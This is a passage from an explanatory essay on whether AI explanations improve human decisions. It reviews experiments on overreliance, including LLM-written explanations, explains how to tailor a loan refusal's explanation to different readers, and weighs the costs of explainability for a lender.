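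The researchers therefore chose tasks that people and the model did about equally well. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The model was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions. One group saw the model's answer and its confidence as a percentage. Other groups also saw an explanation. For the reviews, this was a set of highlighted words, and for the LSAT questions, it was a short argument written by an expert.

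On the beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time on their own, 89% when they saw the model's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw the words behind its answer. Explanations didn't significantly improve accuracy on the other two tasks either. On the beer reviews and the LSAT, explaining the model's answer tended to make people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

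For the book reviews, by contrast, explanations raised accuracy by about 5 points even when the model was wrong, perhaps because most people could have spotted those mistakes unaided. Explanations therefore don't always increase overreliance. But they added no measurable benefit over a confidence score, which takes a second to read.

### The reader's cost of checking

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports five experiments on when people bother to use an explanation. In total, 731 people had to work out which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some people also saw the AI's route to that exit. When the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall, so anyone who followed it could see the mistake.

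| Change | Effect on overreliance |
|---|---|
| Drawing the route on a small or medium maze | No clear effect |
| Drawing the route on a large maze | Fell |
| Listing the route in words ("left, left, up") instead of drawing it | Rose to about the level with no explanation |
| Turning the line blue after it crossed a wall | Fell to zero, though only 15 people saw this version |
| Paying 50 cents instead of 1 cent per correct answer | Fell |

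Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people often choose to over-rely on a model. People can do the task themselves, check the model's advice, or accept it with no effort. In the maze experiments, a line drawn along the route didn't help on a small maze, because following it took about as much work as finding the exit. On a large maze, the line saved a long search. Written directions took so much effort to follow that people did no better with them than without them. In the last experiment, people could give up part of their pay to get an explanation, and they gave up more for a drawn route than for a written one.

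Expressed as a rough formula, checking is worthwhile if

chance the advice is wrong × chance the check reveals it × cost of the mistake > cost of the reader's time

Suppose a model that advises a loan officer is wrong in 10% of cases and each mistake costs the lender £60. Reading the explanation takes four minutes, which costs £1.67 at £25 an hour. This is worthwhile if the explanation reveals half of the mistakes, saving £3 per case, but not if it reveals only a fifth, saving £1.20. Even when checking would save the lender money, an officer who has to clear a fixed number of files a day and never hears about his mistakes gains nothing by doing it.

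Many of the disappointing results arose because the explanations did little to make the advice easier to check. People took about 17 seconds to judge a review in the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, so highlighted words could save them little work. Checking an argument about an LSAT question may take as much thought as answering it, and a doctor given a heat map still has to read the X-ray. Vasconcelos and colleagues make the same point about an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, in which people estimated the calories in a photographed meal. The explanation listed the calories in each ingredient, which are about as hard to judge as the total.

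The theory is less good at explaining why explanations sometimes make decisions worse. If people ignore explanations that are too much work, their decisions should stay the same, but showing people the model's weights made them worse at correcting its price for the unusual flat. Some people also seem to treat the mere presence of an explanation as a reason to accept the advice. The written maze directions didn't have this effect, but a long list of turns is not very persuasive.

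The mazes were also unusually favourable to explanation, because a route that reaches an exit without crossing a wall proves that the exit is right. A SHAP chart can't prove that a borrower will default, since it can be perfectly faithful to the model even when the prediction is wrong. The closest equivalent in lending may be an explanation that cites a fact the officer can look up. For example, he can check a reported missed payment in March against the bank statement.

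### Averages across many studies

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 33 studies in which people chose between options. On average, people given advice with an explanation were 0.52 standard deviations more accurate than people given no advice (the standard deviation describes how much individuals vary). They were only 0.09 standard deviations more accurate than people given advice alone. If the standard deviation is 10 percentage points, these differences are about 5 points and 1 point. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the advice.

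Even the 1 point may be an overestimate. The effect was 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias, such as those that excluded participants after the fact, but 0.05 in studies with a low risk, which is not significantly different from zero. The effect did not differ significantly between feature attributions, counterfactuals and examples of similar cases.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, are more hopeful. They reanalysed 74 studies that Vaccaro and colleagues had combined in 2024, and compared people working with AI against the better of the person or the AI alone. When people got explanations but never learned the right answers, the combination did worse by 0.31. When they also learned the right answer after each case, it did better by 0.30, although the range of plausible values (−0.18 to 0.48)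 includes zero.

Feedback could plausibly teach people which explanations are warning signs. But only 10 of the 74 studies provided it, and none assigned it at random, so something else about those studies may explain the difference. Even when Bansal and colleagues told people after each review whether they had been right, explanations didn't help. Loan officers would also have to wait months or years for feedback, and they would never find out whether the people they refused would have repaid.

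### Explanations written by language models

A language model can turn a chart of SHAP scores into a readable paragraph. In a 2025 study by Martens and colleagues, people found such paragraphs more convincing than the SHAP output alone in 93% of cases. They also better understood the reasoning of the model being explained, but were no more or less likely to agree with it.

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested whether written explanations improve decisions. They asked 320 people to judge whether someone earned more than a certain income or whether a student would pass a course. OpenAI's GPT-4o provided predictions that were right roughly 70% of the time. One group saw only the predictions, and the others also got neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanations.

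The explanations had no significant effect on accuracy. People who saw the neutral explanation followed the model significantly more often than those who saw only the prediction, and much of the increase came from cases where the model was wrong. The explanations also didn't make people's confidence a better guide to whether they were right. The extremely persuasive text slowed decisions down, even though timing began only after the whole text had appeared. Everyone learned the right answer after each decision, so this is another case where feedback didn't make explanations useful.

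In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) used science and maths problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The problems were too hard for most of the 125 participants. Each participant saw eight answers from a language model, four of them wrong, and had to say which were right.

| What people saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Correct judgements |
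|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Answer and full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Answer and summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Answer and an argument for it | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Answer and arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and one-sided arguments are "persuasive but not informative", and that only arguments on both sides help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures don't fully support this. The full reasoning led people to accept many more right answers and no more wrong ones, and it produced just as many correct judgements as the two-sided arguments. Each group also judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the fall from 54.2% to 46.9% could easily be due to chance.

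As with the doctors' marked X-rays, the best choice depends on how often the model is right. If people kept accepting right and wrong answers at the rates in the table, one-sided arguments would lead to more correct judgements than two-sided ones whenever the model was right more than about 64% of the time. With a model that is right 95% of the time, people would judge correctly 72% of the time with one-sided arguments and 67% with two-sided ones, but they would be correct 95% of the time if they accepted every answer.

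*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found a large benefit from explanations written by a language model. In its experiment, people answering LSAT questions were right 48.5% of the time when they saw only a model's answer and 72.5% when they also saw such an explanation. The model itself was right 60% of the time. People given these explanations corrected 47.5% of the model's mistakes, the highest rate of any group. People given explanations written by experts were right 55.5% of the time.

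This may be the same effect as in the large maze, since a good argument can make a hard logic question easier to check than to solve. But that doesn't explain why the experts' arguments did so much worse, so the result needs to be replicated. It also may not carry over to lending. An LSAT question contains everything needed to work out the answer, but no paragraph can prove that a borrower will default or a student will fail. Marusich and colleagues tested predictions much closer to a loan officer's work, and found that fluent text made people more willing to follow the model but no more accurate.

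A written explanation can also do more harm when readers have no way to check it. Steyvers and colleagues found in 2025 that people overestimate how accurate a language model is when it explains its answers. According to *Is That Clear?* (2026), Kim and colleagues found that explanations made people rely more on a language model's answers, while sources helped them reject wrong ones. This fits the theory about the effort of checking if opening a source is quicker than researching the question yourself.

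### From online volunteers to office staff

Almost all of these experiments used people who take online studies for pay, usually in a single short session. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues paid participants a fixed fee regardless of their accuracy. Since higher bonuses reduced overreliance in the mazes, staff who are accountable for their decisions might check more carefully than these participants, though staff with a daily quota might check less. With experience, an officer learns where a model tends to fail but may also stop reading explanations that look the same every day.

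Some studies don't measure people's decisions. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) included GPT-4o among the judges of its written explanations, so its finding that wrong judgements became more confident with more information isn't good evidence about people. Other studies ask people whether they trust a model or like its explanations, and the answers can be misleading. In the first experiment with flats, people who saw the weights of the two-input model were more confident in its predictions than people with the eight-input black box, but they followed them no more closely. Palod and colleagues found that people called the one-sided arguments helpful 83% of the time and the full reasoning 57%, although the full reasoning led to slightly more correct judgements. The British experiment on loan decisions found a similar mismatch between feeling informed and catching mistakes.

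Buçinca and colleagues tested designs that make people think before they accept advice, for example by making them wait for it. The designs reduced overreliance, but people also accepted less of the good advice. People did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. A lender that chose software by surveying its loan officers would probably reject those designs.

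## Can one explanation serve every audience, and how much is worth paying for?

Several people besides the loan officer may need an explanation of the same decision. When the first lender's scorecard gives an applicant 555 points and she needs 600, the engineer, the validator, the officer and the applicant each have different questions about it. An explanation that answered all of them would be far too long for the applicant.

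### Four versions of one refusal

The engineer needs the complete record, which might look like this:

> The application was refused under version 7 of the scorecard because it scored 555 points, below the cut-off of 600. The score was made up of a base of 450, plus 40 for income, 15 for card use, 30 for payment history and 20 for time at address. Card use was 80%, from a balance of £4,000 on a £5,000 limit. The credit bureau data was dated 3 March.

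The engineer can use this record to rerun the case and check, for instance, whether the card balance was out of date. It leaves out the applicant's name and address because she doesn't need them to find a fault.

The validator's version is about the model:

> Among the 1,200 test borrowers with card use above 75%, the model predicted 96 defaults and 103 occurred. Points for card use never rise as card use rises. In a sample of 400 refusal letters, 398 gave the reasons in the stored record.

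Our applicant appears in it only if her letter is in the sample. One refusal can't show whether the model misjudges a whole group of borrowers, so her details would be a distraction.

The officer gets something he can act on:

> The application was refused because its score was 45 points too low. The largest shortfalls were in card use and payment history. The credit file shows missed payments in March and June last year. These need to be checked against the bank statements before the decision is confirmed.

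The officer doesn't get the full table of points. He handles fifty files a day, and checking a fact is a better use of his time than studying the table. An officer who knows the table could also coach applicants to narrowly pass the cut-off.

The applicant receives a letter:

> We have refused your loan, mainly because you use 80% of your card limit and missed payments in March and June last year. If you had used less than 30% of your limit, we would have approved the loan. If any of this is wrong, or you would like a person to review the decision, you can call us.

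The letter leaves out the points, mainly to stop rivals from copying the scorecard. But leaving out the rest of her data could harm her. In the British experiment on loan decisions, people who saw a plain list of the available data were best at noticing that the algorithm had ignored something important. So the letter should also tell her how to get a copy of everything the lender holds about her.

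### When two versions disagree

Suppose a lender rejects an applicant and sends her a letter with reasons based on comparing her with people who only just passed. That comparison makes her card use the main reason. The officer's screen compares her with the average applicant, which puts payment history first, so when she calls, he tells her that payment history was the main problem. Both calculations are correct, but the lender will seem to have changed its story. It can prevent this by choosing one comparison, calculating the reasons once, and using the stored result for every version of the explanation.

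This matters even more for the second lender. If it runs SHAP once for the letter and again for the officer's screen, the two random samples can produce different reasons. It also has to keep each old model so an engineer can still reproduce that model's refusals.

Some apparent contradictions are harmless. The validator's report may rank payment history as the most important input across all applicants, even though card use was the main reason for this refusal. Labelling each ranking as covering either all applicants or one person should be enough to avoid confusion.

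Simplifying an explanation can also make it false. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021) notes that a detailed explanation may be accurate but useless to some readers, and a brief one may be clear but incomplete. An incomplete explanation is acceptable as long as everything in it is true. If someone at the lender shortens "the share of your card limit that you use" to "your card debt", the letter is wrong, because the same £4,000 debt on a £20,000 limit would be 20% and would have earned full marks. Software can check a counterfactual before the letter goes out by entering card use of 29% and confirming that the total reaches 600.

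The officer should also have a copy of the letter. *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI* (2026) describes explanation as something several people do together, sometimes with an intermediary who passes it on to those affected. This works only if the organisation gives its staff time to do it.

### Who gets explanations in practice

The best-known study of how organisations use explanations, *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2019), is now old. It drew on interviews with about fifty people at about thirty organisations. Explanations of individual predictions went mostly to engineers, who used them to check models before release. Of the eight uses in the study's main table, five served engineers, three served other staff, such as loan officers, and none served the people affected. Even a tool that produced counterfactuals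 about access to Medicare was for engineers.

The interviews suggest several reasons. The explanations often clashed with what experts in the field believed, sometimes because the model had picked up a meaningless correlation. Some organisations therefore had a person review each explanation before users saw it. Good counterfactuals were hard to compute quickly, and some explanations risked exposing private data. Many organisations also had no clear idea why they wanted explanations, and one researcher's account suggests that some executives treated them as a formality.

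American lenders were already telling applicants why they had been refused in 2019, so the finding applies to the new software tools, not to explanations in general. Most of the organisations with such tools belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that promotes good practice, so they were probably more interested in transparency than other organisations.

Newer surveys don't show whether this has changed, because they cover other questions. In *Position* (2026), 18 of 43 researchers and practitioners said they used inherently interpretable models. That is encouraging, but the sample is small and the figure doesn't show who read the results. A survey of 300 bank executives in June and July 2026 found that 63% would consider less transparent AI in return for better performance, according to EconoTimes' *63% of Bank Executives Would Trade AI Transparency for Performance*. Only 18% said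 their banks had fully working governance for AI models. SAS and Microsoft, which sell AI to banks, sponsored the survey.

Lack of skill may be as big an obstacle as lack of interest. *Policy alone is probably not the solution* (2025) describes two experiments in which 194 participants on a graduate course designed explanations for the users of a medical device. Like the people on most real projects, they had no special training in explaining AI to users, and they struggled to produce meaningful explanations. The paper concludes that written policies alone probably won't solve the problem.

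### Published schemes for matching explanations to readers

Three published schemes offer designers some help. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, wrote its guidance with the Alan Turing Institute, a British research institute. The ICO's *What goes into an explanation?* lists six types of explanation:

- rationale, the reasons for the decision
- responsibility, who built and runs the system and whom to ask for a review
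- data, what information the system used
- fairness, how the organisation avoids bias
- safety and performance, how accurate and reliable the system is
- impact, what effects the system may have on people and society

The guidance also separates explanations of how an organisation designed and managed its system, which the validator mostly needs, from explanations of a single decision, which the applicant mostly needs. Her letter covers rationale, data and responsibility, and the lender could put the other three types of explanation on its website. According to the ICO's *Part 2*, the guidance is good practice and not a statutory code. It is under review because of a 2025 change in the law, according to the ICO's *Explaining decisions made with AI*.

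*Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability* (2025), from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, starts with what the reader needs. It covers ten groups, including developers, users, auditors and the "AI subject", who is the applicant in our example. It follows a system from first idea to retirement and classifies readers' needs by expertise, scope and depth, among other things. A designer can then look for a suitable form, such as text, a chart or an interactive tool, and a method that produces it. For our applicant, the lender would look for a short text that explains one decision and assumes no expertise, and a counterfactual fits that well.

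Phillips and colleagues wrote their four principles for NIST, the American standards agency. They work best as tests of a finished system:

1. It gives evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes.
2. The intended readers can understand them.
3. They correctly reflect how the system produced the output.
4. The system operates only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is confident enough in its output.

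The ICO's list is the easiest to turn into a letter. A lender could cover all six types in ten pages, but if nobody read them, the letter would fail NIST's second test. NIST's fourth test may be the most valuable for the loan officer, since in the experiments with flats, a warning about an unusual case helped people correct the model, while seeing its weights did not. The three schemes complement each other well, but a lender that followed them all would still have to decide how much to spend.

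### Weighing benefits against costs

Beaudouin and colleagues propose a method for that decision, in three steps:

1. Describe the context. Who will read the explanation, and how much time and expertise do they have? What harm could the system do? What does the law require? Does the organisation need explanations for its own purposes, such as safety certification?
2. Find out which technical tools are available, including post-hoc methods and models with explanation built in.
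3. Choose the global and local explanations, taking their costs into account. The options include a user's manual for the whole model, a dashboard where people can try out changes, and a log of each decision.

Many costs and benefits are hard to express in money, so *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* suggests scoring each one as low, medium or high. Benefits generally rise with the harm a system could do, so a detailed explanation is worth a lot after a serious accident and very little for a television recommendation.

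Under this method, the best explanation is the one whose total benefit to society exceeds its total cost by the most. This is stricter than requiring only that benefits exceed costs. Suppose a short letter costs €10,000 a year and brings €100,000 in benefits, while a letter with a dashboard costs €150,000 and brings €180,000. Both are worthwhile, but the short letter's net benefit is €60,000 higher.

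Scores of low, medium and high can't settle a close case like this one, because nobody can subtract two "mediums" from a "high". They are more useful as a checklist to keep an organisation from overlooking a cost. The method counts benefits to everyone, but the lender pays most of the costs and the applicant gets much of the benefit, so a lender that counts only its own profit will tend to explain too little.

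### A €100 million loan book

In the trade credit study, the neural network's lead of 15 to 20 basis points over the best GAMs was worth €150,000 to €200,000 a year on €100 million of loans. A lender that chose the network would have to pay for post-hoc explanations out of that sum. Suppose it receives 20,000 applications a year. The table includes only costs that the lender would not have with a GAM.

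| Extra cost each year | Assumption | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | Half a cent per application | €100 |
| Building and maintaining explanations | Half of one engineer's time, at €100,000 a year | €50,000 |
| Validation | 50 extra days at €900 | €45,000 |
| Checking letters | 400 letters, 30 minutes each, at €50 an hour | €10,000 |
| Complaints and legal advice | A guess | €20,000 |
| **Total** | | **€125,100** |

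The network comes out ahead by €24,900 to €74,900 a year. Only the 15 to 20 basis points come from research. The other inputs are assumptions, and a modest change can reverse the result. If the network raises the yearly chance of a €300,000 legal dispute by ten percentage points, it adds €30,000 in expected costs, which is more than the gain at 15 basis points but less than the gain at 20.

The size of the loan book matters more than any single cost. If complaints and computing grow with the loan book and the other costs stay fixed, the lender breaks even at about €81 million of loans with a gain of 15 basis points, and at about €58 million with 20. With €1 billion of loans, it would gain more than €1 million a year after costs, so the argument for a readable model would have to be based on something other than the lender's profit.

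The gain is also uncertain, because it comes from one simulation in which borrowers accepted whatever interest rate a model set. If the gain is all or nothing, the lender should pay for the explanations only if it is at least 63% to 83% sure that the gain exists. A lender that picked boosted trees would pay most of these costs and gain nothing, because the trees earned no more than the GAMs in that study.

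Beaudouin and colleagues would also count the effects on everyone else, which makes the network look worse. Any extra profit that came from charging borrowers more only moves money from them to the lender, so it doesn't count as a benefit to society. If a readable model would also help 20 more people a year overturn a wrong refusal, and each such refusal costs the applicant €1,000, the network's advantage shrinks by another €20,000 a year. But a more accurate model might also benefit some good borrowers by approving them when a GAM would refuse them.

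### Should a right to reasons depend on its cost?

Some people would object to the whole calculation. If the applicant has a right to know why the lender refused her, it shouldn't matter whether telling her is profitable or even good for society overall. SCL's *Explaining AI decision making* reports that a draft of the ICO and Turing guidance took a similar view, that people who would expect an explanation from a human should expect one from those accountable for an AI system. The benefit of explaining a decision as small as the one on CK's €10 phone contract would look tiny in almost any calculation, so people with small claims would be the first to stop getting explanations.

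Beaudouin and colleagues can reply that they use costs and benefits mainly where the law requires an explanation but doesn't specify its form. Rights also have limits. The Court of Justice of the European Union allows an authority or a court to weigh CK's right against a company's trade secrets. Few people would want a right to an explanation from every machine. *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* borrows the example of a smart toaster that has to explain how it determined that the bread is ready, a requirement that might stop a company from making the toaster.

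This reply works for how to explain a decision but not for whether to explain it. Beaudouin and colleagues trace a government's duty to explain to constitutional rights, such as the right to due process, which was at issue in a case teachers brought against the Houston school district. People and courts must be able to understand a government's decision and repeat it to check for errors. Yet Beaudouin and colleagues write that laws generally require explanations when the collective benefits exceed the costs. If that were the only basis for the duty, a government could stop explaining its decisions whenever explanations became too expensive.

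A lender can respect the right and still consider costs if it always gives accurate reasons and chooses its model based on cost. With only €20 million of loans, the neural network would earn an extra €30,000 to €40,000 a year, while explaining it properly would cost about €109,000 under the same assumptions. The lender could make the network profitable by skipping the checks and sending vague letters, but its applicants would then lose out. It should use the GAM and give up the extra profit.
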